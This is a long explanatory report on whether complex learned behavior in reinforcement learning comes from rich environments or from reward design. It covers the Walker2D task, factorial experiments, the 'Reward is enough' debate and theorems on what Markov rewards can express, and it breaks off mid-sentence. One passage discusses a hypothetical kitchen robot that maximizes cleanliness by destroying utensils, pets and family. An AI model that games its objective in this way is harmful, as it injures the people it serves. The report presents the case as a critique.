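# Environment richness versus reward design as the source of complex learned behavior

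## What a designer specifies when training an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. The method has produced programs that play board games, simulated bodies that walk, and robots that handle objects. Developers now also use it to train language models.

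Agents trained this way sometimes learn emergent behavior, meaning behavior that no reward term specifies. For example, a simulated body that earns reward for moving forward may learn to swing its legs in turn, although the reward includes nothing about legs. Researchers disagree about the source of emergent behavior. Some credit the richness of the environment, meaning the variety and difficulty of the situations the agent meets in training, including those created by other agents. Others credit reward design, which means choosing and weighting reward terms to obtain a wanted behavior. Part of it may also come from settings that few people would classify as either, such as the rule that ends an attempt when the body falls over.

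### The loop, the return and the policy

*Walker2D* is a small, complete example of the method. It is a task in Gymnasium, a widely used open-source library of training environments. The walker is a two-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane, with six hinges connecting its torso, thighs, lower legs and feet. Every 0.008 seconds of simulated time, the agent receives an observation of 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the six joint angles, the velocities of all these, and the forward velocity. It then outputs six numbers between −1 and 1, which set the torques at the hinges. A physics simulator computes how the body moves and returns a reward and the next observation. One attempt, or episode, lasts at most 1,000 steps, which is eight seconds.

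The mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto define it by a set of states, a set of actions and a function p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ and reward r. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. The walker's state consists of the positions and velocities of its parts, and the simulator computes its transitions from the laws of motion. The observation omits one piece of the state, the distance the walker has covered.

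At each step the walker's reward is

reward = 1 + forward velocity − 0.001 × (sum of the squared torques).

The 1 is a bonus for every step on which the walker is "healthy", meaning its torso is between 0.8 and 2.0 units high and tilts by no more than one radian. The last term discourages effort, but it cannot exceed 0.006 because there are only six torques, each at most 1.

Training aims at the return, the sum of rewards over time. Usually a discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less:

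G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away (0.8 seconds for the walker) counts for about 37 percent of its full value. With γ = 0.999, it counts for about 90 percent. The designer's choice of γ therefore sets how much a stumble one second from now should matter.

The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. In practice a neural network computes the policy, and a learning algorithm runs many episodes and adjusts the network's weights to increase the expected return. Without discounting, a walker that stands still for the whole episode gets a return of about 1,000. One that travels at 2 meters per second and stays up gets about 3,000, and one that lunges forward at 3 meters per second and falls after 100 steps gets about 400. No term in the reward penalizes falling, so a fall lowers the return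 only because it ends the episode and the walker collects no further reward.

### The list of design choices

Somebody has to write all of this down before training starts.

| What the designer writes | The walker's default setting |
|---|---|
| Reward | Forward velocity, plus 1 per healthy step, minus a small cost for torque |
| Dynamics and body | Seven body parts, six hinges, a friction value for each foot, a physics simulator |
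| Observations and actions | 17 numbers in, six torques out, every 0.008 seconds |
| Starts and endings of episodes | An upright start with random offsets of at most 0.005; the episode ends at a fall or after 1,000 steps |
| Distribution of tasks | One task: forward, over the same ground every time |
| Learning algorithm and initial network | The user's own choice |

The reward fills one of the table's six rows, and its share of current robotics software is similar. In *mjlab* (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026), every simulation step passes through eight stages, one of which computes the reward. The others apply actions, advance the physics, check whether the episode should end, reset it, issue commands such as a target speed, trigger events such as a push, and assemble observations. *Isaac Lab* (2025), a larger framework on which mjlab's design is based, divides the work in much the same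 way.

Some design choices go unnoticed for years. According to Gymnasium's documentation, the left foot of the walker had a friction of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9 in versions 2 to 4, so every agent trained on those versions learned to move with a right foot that slipped more easily than the left.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a distribution of tasks formally as a contextual MDP, which adds to an ordinary MDP a context that stays fixed within an episode and changes between episodes. The context might be the random seed that generates a game level. In Procgen, a suite of such games, researchers usually train an agent on 200 levels and test it on the full range. In these terms, a richer environment has a wider spread of contexts. But a context can change the reward as well as the dynamics, the starting states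 and the observations. For example, a self-driving car with a new destination has a new reward. More varied tasks may therefore also bring more varied rewards.

Sutton and Barto recommend putting knowledge about *how* to do a task in the initial policy (the last row) rather than in the reward. In their example, a chess agent rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them and lose the game. When designers follow this advice, the starting network partly determines how the agent ends up behaving, and its influence is large when it is a language model that has already learned from a great deal of text.

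The list is hard to sort into "environment" and "reward". The textbook counts a robot's motors, joints and sensors as part of the environment because the agent cannot change them at will. It counts the computation of the reward as part of the environment for the same reason, so anyone comparing environment with reward has to separate them first. Other items can be counted as part of either the agent or the environment. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers one such item, a step that processes observations before they reach the learner. Many algorithms behave identically under either description, but the assumptions behind theorems about them can hold under one and fail under the other. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system such as a thermostat has agency at all depends on the observer's frame of reference, including where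 the observer draws the boundary between agent and environment.

The effect of a reward depends on the rule for ending an episode. Adding 1 to every reward in a task that never ends raises the value of every state by the same amount, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. If the task ends with a fall, the same addition makes staying upright worth more. Before version 5, a bug gave the walker its bonus on every step, healthy or not, so the bonus was a constant of this kind and rewarded balance only because of the ending rule. Curricula, which order training situations from easy to hard, can also change both the environment and the reward. The curriculum component of mjlab, for example, can move a robot to rougher terrain or change the weights of the reward terms.

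Researchers have studied these choices much less than learning algorithms. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) made this point about simulated walking in *Learning to Locomote*, and noted that a learned policy is the product of both the environment and the algorithm. *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design* (2025), a paper on running electricity grids, still called the subject underexplored.

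### Simon's ant

The idea that a complicated world can make a simple agent look complicated is older than most of these training methods. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed it in *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of his book *The Sciences of the Artificial*, first published in 1969.

Simon described an ant crossing a beach shaped by wind and waves. It climbs a small dune at an angle, goes around a pebble, and stops to meet another ant. Its path is irregular and hard to describe, which Simon attributed to the beach. The ant has a rough sense of where home is and deals with each obstacle as it reaches it. "An ant, viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple," he wrote, and most of the apparent complexity of its behavior reflects its surroundings. Simon called this an empirical hypothesis. One could test it by checking whether a few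 simple properties account for what the ant does, for instance by building an ant-sized machine that climbs steep slopes at an angle and goes around whatever it cannot cross.

Simon's argument assumes that the ant is trying to get home and already has its rules of behavior. Without that goal, it would take a different path across the same beach, so the goal acts something like a reward. A reinforcement-learning agent has to learn its rules, so rough ground can affect its path, its policy, or both. Moving the agent to smooth ground would distinguish these effects. Simon's ant should walk nearly straight on flat sand, but a walker trained on rubble might keep lifting its feet high on a smooth floor, in which case its policy would have absorbed some of the terrain's complexity.

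Simon went on to make the same claim about human beings, but he proposed counting a person's memory as part of the environment. The third edition of his book, *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996), has a chapter on memory as environment. This qualification makes the hypothesis easier to defend but also weaker, since almost any agent will look simple if everything it has learned counts as part of its environment.

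### What a fair comparison requires

Researchers can credit similar behavior to different causes. DeepMind's *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017) gave much of the credit for skilled movement to varied terrain, while Zakka and colleagues describe a humanoid's natural running gait as emerging from their reward, which favors matching a commanded speed and penalizes faults such as foot slip and abrupt changes of action. The reward-is-enough hypothesis (2021) goes further and proposes that the pursuit of reward drives intelligence in general. A successful demonstration cannot settle which cause deserves the credit, because the agent had both an environment and a reward.

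An experimenter can begin by changing either the environment or the reward and keeping the other fixed. Reda and colleagues varied the starting positions in another version of the two-legged walker. They tested policies from starts spread over 30 percent of each joint's range. A policy trained on the narrow default starts earned a return of 644, while one trained on the wider starts earned 2,359. The reward was the same for both, so the gap must come from the training starts.

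That still leaves open whether wider starts would help as much under another reward. To find out, one has to cross the two factors. Rocke (2025), in *Factorial Designs at Two Levels*, defines a factorial design as one that tests every combination of the settings. The learning algorithm, the initial network and the amount of training should stay the same throughout, and the score must not be the return. Agents with different rewards earn returns in different units. The share of unseen obstacle courses that a walker finishes would do, and here are some invented scores of that kind, in percent:

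| | Reward for speed only | Reward for speed, posture and foot height |
|---|---|---|
| **Flat ground** | 10 | 20 |
| **Varied terrain** | 30 | 80 |

The best set-up beats the worst by 70 points, but the terrain's share of that gain depends on which change is made first. If the terrain is changed first, it adds 20 points and the reward adds 50. If the reward is changed first, it adds 10 and the terrain adds 60. The terrain's share is therefore 29 percent or 86 percent for the same final agent. If the two changes together had added only 30 points, the terrain would have added 20 and the reward 10 in either order, and dividing the gain between them would have made sense. The other 40 points are an interaction, a gain that appears only when both changes are present. Bailey (2017), in *Inference from Randomized (Factorial) Experiments*, notes that the statistician R. A. Fisher developed the notion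 for factorial experiments.

Averaging the two orders gives the terrain 40 points and the reward 30, but these figures depend on which four set-ups the experimenter picked. A summary of many runs also depends on how often each reward is used. Varied terrain improves the average score by 24 points if nine in ten walkers train with the speed-only reward, and by 56 if nine in ten train with the longer reward, even though the effect of terrain under each reward is the same in both cases.

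Geneticists long ago had a similar dispute over genes and upbringing. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, argued that when causes interact, the result can't be divided into an amount due to each. When two men lay bricks, one can count each man's bricks, but when one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of brick. Lewontin allowed one exception, the additive case, in which each factor makes the same difference regardless of the other. Otherwise, he argued, researchers should study the norm of reaction, which is the outcome for each genotype in each environment. He gave data on the survival of fruit-fly larvae at three temperatures, where the lines for different chromosomes cross, so a chromosome that is better at one temperature can be worse at another. Northcott,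 writing more than thirty years later, extended the case against using the analysis of variance to measure how strong a cause is. For trained agents, the counterpart of the norm of reaction is the whole table of outcomes for each reward in each environment, and filling it takes many training runs. Interactions are also easy to miss, since detecting one takes more runs than detecting the effect of a single factor.

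Interactions between environment and reward do occur in real training. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) ran every combination of three environments, six kinds of network and a set of exploration bonuses ten times and measured success. Exploration bonuses are extra rewards for observations that are new to the agent. With an LSTM, a common network with a memory, one bonus raised the success rate by 0.03 where the agent had to find and remember an invisible path, by 0.48 where it had to look at a cue and recall it at a junction, and by 0.02 where it had to repeat a list of symbols backwards. The effect also depended on the network. On the invisible path, the same bonus raised the success rate of another design, GatedDeltaNet, from 0.17 to 0.63. The three environments are different tasks and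 do not form a scale from poor to rich, so these results are evidence of interaction but do not measure the value of variety itself.

The same experiments show that behavior can be hard to predict from the reward. Malegaonkar and colleagues added a small penalty for each step off the invisible path. This did not change the best possible policy, because a perfect agent never steps off the path. But without a bonus, every network's success rate fell to zero, because the agents stayed on squares with no penalty and stopped looking for the path.

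The rest of this report separates three questions about trained agents. The first is which combinations of environment, reward and everything else the designer specifies produce complex behavior. The second is whether writing a shorter reward and a richer environment reduces the work of specification or moves it into the terrain generator, the ending rule and the choice of tasks. The third is how much of an agent's learned behavior anyone can predict from the training setup alone.

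## The argument that maximizing reward is enough for intelligence

The best-known argument that reward can produce intelligence is *Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, all then at DeepMind. They proposed that perception, memory, language, social skill and the other abilities people associate with intelligence all serve the single goal of maximizing reward in some environment. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and reports no new experiments.

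Silver and colleagues argued against the habit in AI research of giving each ability its own objective. Researchers had treated perception as labeling objects, language partly as parsing sentences, and social intelligence as finding an equilibrium in a game. Silver and colleagues thought one generic objective could replace all of these. Their argument depends on a rich environment, which they did not present as a rival explanation to reward.

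### From one reward to many abilities

"Reward is enough" gives the example of a squirrel whose reward might be satiation. To keep its hunger low, the squirrel has to recognize good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places, and bluff other squirrels that might steal them. Nothing in the reward refers to memory or deceit. A kitchen robot might similarly be rewarded for cleanliness, as judged by a person who looks in now and then. It has to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, remember where they are, guess from conversation when a mess is coming, and persuade young children to make less mess.

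Silver and colleagues start from the premise that nature is so complex that an animal needs many abilities to get much reward in it, so any behavior that maximizes reward there displays those abilities. They also conjecture that a powerful agent improving by trial and error in such an environment will in practice learn to behave this way.

Some notation helps to separate the logic from the facts. For an environment E and a reward R, let V be the highest expected return that any policy can reach. Let V₋ₐ be the highest return of any policy that lacks some ability a, such as memory. The need for that ability is

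need(a) = V(E, R) − V₋ₐ(E, R).

If the need for an ability is above zero, every policy that maximizes return has that ability by definition, because policies without it fall short of V. It is an empirical question whether the need is large for many abilities in natural environments, and whether a learning agent gets close enough to V that it must have them. The size of the need depends on both the environment E and the reward R. If nuts lay on the ground all year, a squirrel could stay full without remembering anything. If the reward were zero at every step, the need would be zero for every ability, however rich the environment.

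Silver and colleagues believe that maximizing any of a great many rewards would be enough for intelligence. They imagine an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it may need to classify pebbles, find beaches, understand tides, persuade people to help, quarry new pebbles and found a pebble-collecting company. The example depends on the reward having no upper limit, because if only the first pebble counted, the agent could get the full reward by taking a short walk along a beach.

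"Reward Is Enough" uses AlphaZero as its main example of a working program. AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. In Go, its reward is 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had split Go into openings, shape, tactics and endgames, and defined a different objective for each. AlphaZero used only the single reward, and learned new openings, a balance between influence and territory, and a habit of playing safe when ahead. In chess, the same algorithm learned other abilities, such as keeping its pieces mobile and its king safe.

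AlphaZero was rewarded for winning in both games, so only the game changed. The comparison therefore shows that the environment determined which abilities AlphaZero acquired, although Silver and colleagues present it as evidence for the importance of reward. Testing how much the reward matters would require training with several rewards in one game, and the paper includes no such comparison.

### What counts as environment

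The paper follows Sutton and Barto's textbook in counting the agent's body and the reward signal as part of the environment. The environment also includes the other agents it meets, the states it starts from and the event that ends an episode, so the agent is only the decision-making system. Silver and colleagues treat varied tasks as the changing circumstances of one long life. For example, an animal that eats fruit may come to a new tree every day, and may suffer an injury or a drought. On these definitions, five of the six rows in the walker's table of design choices belong to the environment, and only the row with the learning algorithm and the initial network belongs to the agent.

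The title "Reward is enough" is somewhat misleading, because the hypothesis presupposes something very like the environment-richness thesis, which holds that varied and difficult surroundings can produce complex behavior from a simple reward. Silver and colleagues expect sophisticated abilities to come from "simple rewards in complex environments", and they limit their conjecture about learning to complex environments. They also concede that the particular environment, the learning algorithm and its built-in biases will affect how fast and how far abilities emerge, and that learning would fail in some environments one could construct.

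"Reward is Enough" disputes the view that general intelligence requires a carefully designed reward. Its argument suggests that, in a factorial experiment varying reward and environment, the choice among many reasonable rewards would make little difference to an agent's abilities once the environment is rich enough. The paper takes no position on which rich environment would produce the most intelligence, and notes that human brains acquire sophisticated abilities in any culture.

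This prediction is about the abilities an agent will have, not how it will behave. Vacslav Glukhov, an AI researcher at JPMorgan Chase, observed in *Reward is not enough* (2022) that the kitchen robot could also maximize cleanliness by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. Such a robot would still need good perception and motor control, but it would not need the social skill of coaxing children to be tidy. The example therefore shows a gap in the argument as well as a danger, because cleanliness requires social skill only if no policy without that skill does equally well.

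Adding prohibitions to the reward or the environment could rule out the destructive policy. Glukhov anticipated this reply and answered that a person would then have to write the prohibitions and check them again when the family gains a pet or a child, since nobody wants a robot to learn by trial and error that killing is bad. His answer seems right, and it narrows the dispute, because the choice of reward might have little effect on how capable an agent becomes and still have a very large effect on what the agent does with its capabilities.

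### Circularity and by-products

The psychologist Roitblat argued in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the hypothesis explains nothing. According to Roitblat, Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success at goals by reward, and then explain intelligence as the result of maximizing reward. Roitblat compared them to the character in Molière who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

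Sutton partly accepted this a few months later. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview with the psychologist Stephen Hanson, he said that anything with a general computational ability to maximize reward is intelligent "almost by definition". The charge therefore has some force for intelligence as a whole, but much less for particular abilities. Researchers can test a squirrel's memory without knowing what the squirrel wants, so they could find that a squirrel doesn't need a good memory to stay well fed.

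Roitblat also borrowed an argument from Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, the geneticist who objected to dividing an outcome among interacting causes. Gould and Lewontin criticized biologists for assuming that every feature of an organism exists because it was useful. In their example, ornate decoration in St. Mark's in Venice fills the roughly triangular spaces where the arches meet, but nobody designed the building around those spaces, which are a by-product of using arches.

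A trained agent may also have features of this sort, which come with its body, its network or another ability that did earn reward. The equation above implies that a perfect maximizer will have every ability with a positive need, but it may also have abilities with no need. These by-products are a difficulty for Silver and colleagues' hypothesis, which covers intelligence and its associated abilities in general, but not for the conjecture that a powerful learner with a simple reward would become intelligent in a rich world.

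### Selection needs something to select

Roitblat argued that reward can only select among behaviors that are already available. For example, a mouse in a cave does not learn to fly and navigate by sonar like a bat. Psychologists who trained pigeons to peck a lit key for grain had made a lucky choice without noticing it, because pigeons peck a lit key in a dark box even when they get nothing for it. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, a representation of the board, a list of possible moves and a method for searching ahead, so it never had to discover that players take turns or that stones can't be stacked.

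Sutton told Hanson that reward is enough "for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution". By "enough", the four authors mean that the designer need not state any further objective, not that the agent needs nothing else. Their definitions also count some items on Roitblat's list, such as a mouse's body and the legal moves in Go, as part of the environment. The search method and the network are not part of the environment, and AlphaZero's designers supplied those as well.

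Roitblat's principle also needs a qualification, because learning can combine the elementary actions a designer supplies into behavior that nobody supplied. The walker's actions are six torques, and a gait is a long sequence of them that no programmer wrote down. Glukhov instead drew the limit between optimizing and inventing. If a signal travels N times through noisy channels, the chance of error falls roughly as fᴺ, with f below 1, while the resources needed grow in proportion to N. Trial and error can find the best N, but Glukhov argued that it would not invent block codes, which protect a whole block of data by adding a small summary of it. Reward-trained programs are now evidence against the general claim that trial and error cannot invent. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, began with about a hundred thousand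 human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proof checker.

The harder problem is whether the agent ever tries the right combination. In the invisible-path experiments by Malegaonkar and colleagues, agents with no exploration bonus stopped searching for the path after a small change to the reward, even though the task still required them to find it. Results like this cast doubt on the conjecture about learning but don't affect the claim about what a perfect maximizer would do. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, has questioned the link between training and maximizing more generally, arguing that reward is not what a trained agent aims at.

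Silver and colleagues accept that agents may start with some knowledge, which evolution provides in animals and designers provide in machines. A newborn gazelle, for example, may have to run from a lion before it has had time to learn about lions. But Silver and colleagues expect learned knowledge to matter more as environments become richer and lives longer. An early human might have been born among polar bears or among lions, and might have taken up hunting or farming, and no brain could hold in advance all the knowledge those different lives would require.

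### The comparison with behaviorism

Behaviorism, led in its radical form by B. F. Skinner, was a school of psychology that explained behavior by a history of stimuli, responses and reinforcement. Glukhov argued that states, actions and rewards are the same three things renamed. Silver and colleagues had said their approach differs because a reinforcement-learning agent can build and use an internal state. Glukhov replied that Skinner never denied internal states but considered them secondary.

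This description is unfair to reinforcement learning in general. Sutton pointed out to Hanson that researchers in the field spend their time on what goes on inside the agent, such as its value function, its running estimate of future reward. The description is more accurate for the 2021 paper, which sets aside the nature of the agent and explains behavior from the problem the agent faces.

Noam Chomsky's criticism of Skinner's theory of language, which Roitblat retold, did the most damage to behaviorism. Suppose someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch". Skinner had to assume that some feature of the painting had previously been paired with a reward for saying so. But if the person had said "hideous" or suggested lunch, Skinner could have found a past reward for that too. A theory that can explain any response this way can't predict which one will occur. The squirrel is open to the same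 objection because nobody knows exactly what its reward is. The objection applies much less to artificial agents, because their designers write down the reward before training begins, so anyone can use it to make a prediction and then test it.

### Brains use more than one learning signal

Animals are awkward evidence that a single reward is enough, because their brains seem to use several signals for different jobs. A young songbird could learn to sing from a signal that rises as its song improves. But it also has to choose between practicing and looking for food, and the incentive to practice should be stronger when its song is worse, because it has more to gain. One number sent to the whole brain at each moment cannot do both jobs directly. Birds appear to send different signals to different brain areas instead.

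Perception raises a similar difficulty. Suppose a camper wakes to see a huge spider running toward the tent, and the unpleasant shock retrains the camper's entire brain to make such shocks rarer. The brain could do this by learning not to recognize spiders. A perceptual system should instead learn from its errors about the world, whether or not what it perceives is pleasant.

A defender can reply that a single reward would be adequate in principle. If a bird's reward came only from attracting a mate, practice would raise its later return, and a sufficiently clever bird with a discount factor near 1 would practice. But in its first months it would have to learn from a reward that arrives the following spring. Silver and colleagues also allow an agent to learn from other signals while pursuing its reward, including predictions of what it will observe. Glukhov raised a related worry, that the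 drawbacks and benefits of eyesight to a spider have no common unit, and *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) disputes the assumption that reward can be a single number.

The hypothesis is probably false of birds if the maximizer is the individual bird, learning from one reward during its own life. If the maximizer is instead evolution, which built all these separate signals while maximizing offspring, the hypothesis is close to trivial, because everyone already agrees that evolution produced brains.

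### Evolution as a designer of rewards

Silver and colleagues use both readings. They treat reproductive success as one possible reward signal that drove the emergence of natural intelligence, and suggest that it may explain the brain a baby is born with. Learning from an internal reward may then explain how that brain becomes an adult's. Singh had already worked with Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto on the question "Where do rewards come from?" The 2021 paper cites related work from 2010 for the point that an agent's internal reward can differ from the goal it serves.

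The two levels can be written as one problem inside another. Let F be fitness, for instance the number of surviving offspring, and let an animal begin life with an inherited brain θ₀ and an inherited reward r. Selection tends toward

(θ₀, r) with the highest average of F(life of an animal that starts from θ₀ and learns from r),

where the average runs over the environments that the species meets. The animal itself never sees F. It could not learn much from it anyway, because offspring arrive too late and too rarely to teach it which berries to eat. It learns from hunger, pain, sweetness and curiosity, which worked well enough as stand-ins for its ancestors.

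Natural selection tuned the squirrel's hunger over a very long time, along with its other drives and the brain that learns from them, so hunger is a less simple reward than it looks. In the terms used for robots, the squirrel has a rich environment, a heavily designed reward, and a carefully initialized network. No squirrel has a random brain and an arbitrary reward, such as one for collecting pebbles, so squirrels are evidence of what the three produce together, not of what a rich environment produces without the other two.

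The usual comparisons between species are no better controlled. Silver and colleagues attribute echolocation in bats, song in whales and tool use in chimpanzees to different rewards in different environments, so reward and environment both vary, as do the animals' inherited brains. Comparing children who grow up in different cultures comes closer to isolating one factor, because their inheritance is similar but their surroundings differ. This comparison supports the claim that intelligence does not depend on the details of a rich environment, but it does not test the effect of the choice of reward.

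Reproductive success in a rich world doesn't reliably lead to intelligence either. Glukhov noted that plants are the most successful organisms on Earth by biomass, with bacteria a distant second. A defender could answer that a plant's body is part of its environment, and that a rooted organism has almost no need for memory or planning. The definitions allow this answer, but then the richness of the natural world cannot by itself explain why squirrels are clever. The explanation must also include the squirrel's body, which is also a product of evolution.

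Some combination of surroundings, inherited rewards, inherited structure and a vast amount of selection was sufficient to produce human intelligence. Without an experiment, nobody can say which parts were necessary, or how poor a substitute for each would still work. An experiment could train the same learner in one rich environment under many different rewards, including some as odd as the pebble reward, and then test every agent for the same abilities. Repeating this in a poor environment would show whether the richness of the environment makes the choice of reward unimportant.

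### From 2021 to the "era of experience"

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025), two of the four original authors, returned to the argument and gave reward a larger role. They predicted that agents would learn mainly from long streams of their own interaction with the world, and less from human text. They favored grounded rewards, which measure the consequences of an action. For example, an expert who scores a cake recipe after reading it is judging in advance, while someone who eats the cake and reports how it tasted provides a grounded reward. Exam results, heart rates and carbon dioxide levels can also serve as grounded rewards. An agent that learns from the expert's scores can't discover recipes that the expert undervalues.

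Silver and Sutton restated the old hypothesis cautiously: "there is an argument" that one such signal, optimized very effectively, may be sufficient for broadly capable intelligence. They gave the same reason as before, that a simple goal in a complex environment may require many skills. But they acknowledged that one fixed signal does not seem to produce an assistant that people can direct toward their own goals. As a remedy, they suggested that a neural network could compute the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the world. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction would then be used to correct the network.

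The structure resembles the evolutionary one, with an outer process that chooses the reward and an inner learner that pursues it. It also partly answers Glukhov, since people could change the robot's reward when they see it going wrong, though Silver and Sutton don't promise perfect alignment. In the 2021 argument almost any reward would do, but by 2025 the reward itself needed training. A rich world and a simple signal might still produce the abilities, but they would not make the learner useful to a particular person.

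The emphasis also shifted in teaching. The slides for *Reward is Enough*, a lecture in a 2025 reinforcement-learning course at McGill University, suggest "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a better title. The new title puts the environment, or at least contact with it, on an equal footing with the goal. Precup taught the course with Isabeau Prémont-Schwarz, and the slides do not identify the lecturer. They describe the 2021 paper as a thought experiment. According to the slides, the natural world is definitely rich enough for reward to be enough, some simulated worlds may be, and most environments in reinforcement-learning research definitely are not.

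Sutton has since become more doubtful about simulated worlds. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says …* quotes him as saying on a podcast, "The world is infinitely complex, and any simulation of it is like, microscopic." If this is true, it weakens the 2021 paper's best evidence, because AlphaZero learned entirely inside simulated games. Sutton also said in a July 2026 talk, reported in 胡's *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (2026), that agents should develop like infants, from actions, observations and reward alone, without built-in human knowledge of such things as three-dimensional space. But he and his coauthors wrote in 2021 that infants inherit a good deal from evolution.

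Sutton and Javed call their view the big world hypothesis. In Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), Javed says that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent could not represent the best policy even with unlimited data. The podcast summary in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes the world as far more complex than any agent or simulator. The claim about simulators is separate, because even a simple simulator can be a big world for the agent inside it. Go's rules fit on a page, but the game has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far more than any network can store one by one. A simulator can be much smaller than reality and still be large enough to require memory, planning or cooperation from an agent.

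## Mathematical results on which goals a reward can express

The reward-is-enough hypothesis is easily confused with Sutton's older reward hypothesis. Sutton proposed in 2004 that whatever people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number received over time. His hypothesis concerns which goals a designer can express as a reward, while reward-is-enough concerns the abilities an agent gains by pursuing one. Either could be true without the other. Agents might learn very little from pursuing rewards even if every goal could be written as one, and an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles might become intelligent even if no reward could express certain other goals.

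The reward hypothesis can be proved or disproved mathematically once we define what a goal is and when a reward expresses it. Whether the hypothesis holds depends a good deal on those definitions.

### Alice, Bob and three kinds of task

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who maximizes whatever reward she gives him. Alice can use only a Markov reward, which may depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier.

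Alice's "task" could be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. A ranking of policies lets Alice specify that standing still is better than walking into a fire. With a ranking of trajectories, she might ask Bob to reach the goal safely within 30 steps, or else a nearer subgoal within 20.

A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all earn the same expected return and every other policy earns less. It expresses a ranking of policies or of trajectories if their returns follow that order. Abel and colleagues proved that, for each of these three kinds of task, there is an environment and a task for which no Markov reward works.

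Two states and two actions are enough to show the problem. Suppose a robot walks back and forth between a kitchen and a hall, and in each room it either checks the windows or rests. A policy fixes one action for each room, so there are four policies. Alice accepts any policy that checks at least one room. If the robot starts in the kitchen and the discount factor is 0.9, a policy's return is

V = 5.26 × (reward for its action in the kitchen) + 4.74 × (reward for its action in the hall),

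where 5.26 and 4.74 are the discounted numbers of visits to each room.

Alice wants the three acceptable policies to earn the same return. "Check both" and "check the kitchen only" differ only in the hall, so they tie only if checking and resting earn the same reward there. "Check both" and "check the hall only" tie only if the two actions earn the same reward in the kitchen. If both conditions hold, the robot's choices don't affect its return, so always resting is optimal too.

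A looser criterion rescues this case. Alice could require only that every acceptable policy earns more than every unacceptable one, without a tie at the top. A reward of 1 for each check would then be enough:

| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Check both rooms | 10 |
| Check the kitchen only | 5.26 |
| Check the hall only | 4.74 |
| Check neither | 0 |

The looser criterion doesn't help if Alice wants the robot to check exactly one room, perhaps to save its battery. The return is a sum over rooms, so for every possible reward

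V(both) + V(neither) = V(kitchen only) + V(hall only).

If both acceptable policies earned more than both unacceptable ones, the right side would be larger than the left. Abel and colleagues compared this task to XOR ("one or the other but not both") and found that it cannot be expressed under any dynamics or discount factor.

Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward. The share with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

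Memory can remove the difficulty. The robot's state records only which room it is in. If the state also recorded its last action, Alice could give a reward of 1 whenever the robot does the opposite, and it would learn to check one room and rest in the other. The goals that a reward can express therefore depend on what the designer puts in the state, which is part of the environment.

The problem also disappears if Alice wants one particular policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that every deterministic policy is optimal under some Markov reward. Alice can assign a reward of 1 to the action that the policy prescribes in each state and 0 to any other. She could get the walker to use any gait this way, but the reward would specify the gait state by state, so the gait would not be emergent. The theorems don't distinguish this enormous table of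 rewards from the walker's one-line formula.

### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, looked for a complete description of the goals that a Markov reward can express. They defined a goal as a preference between prospects, which are probability distributions over histories (finite sequences of observations and actions). They proved that a Markov reward can express such a preference if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. The first four come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s.

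| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two prospects, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them. |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with a third prospect, in the same proportion, never changes which is better. |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. |
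| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same experience t before both A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1. |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms guarantee a utility u for each history, such that the better prospect always has the higher expected utility. A designer could already turn this into a reward by paying the agent the change in utility at every step, but the payment might depend on the agent's entire past. The fifth axiom removes that dependence. In terms of utility, it requires

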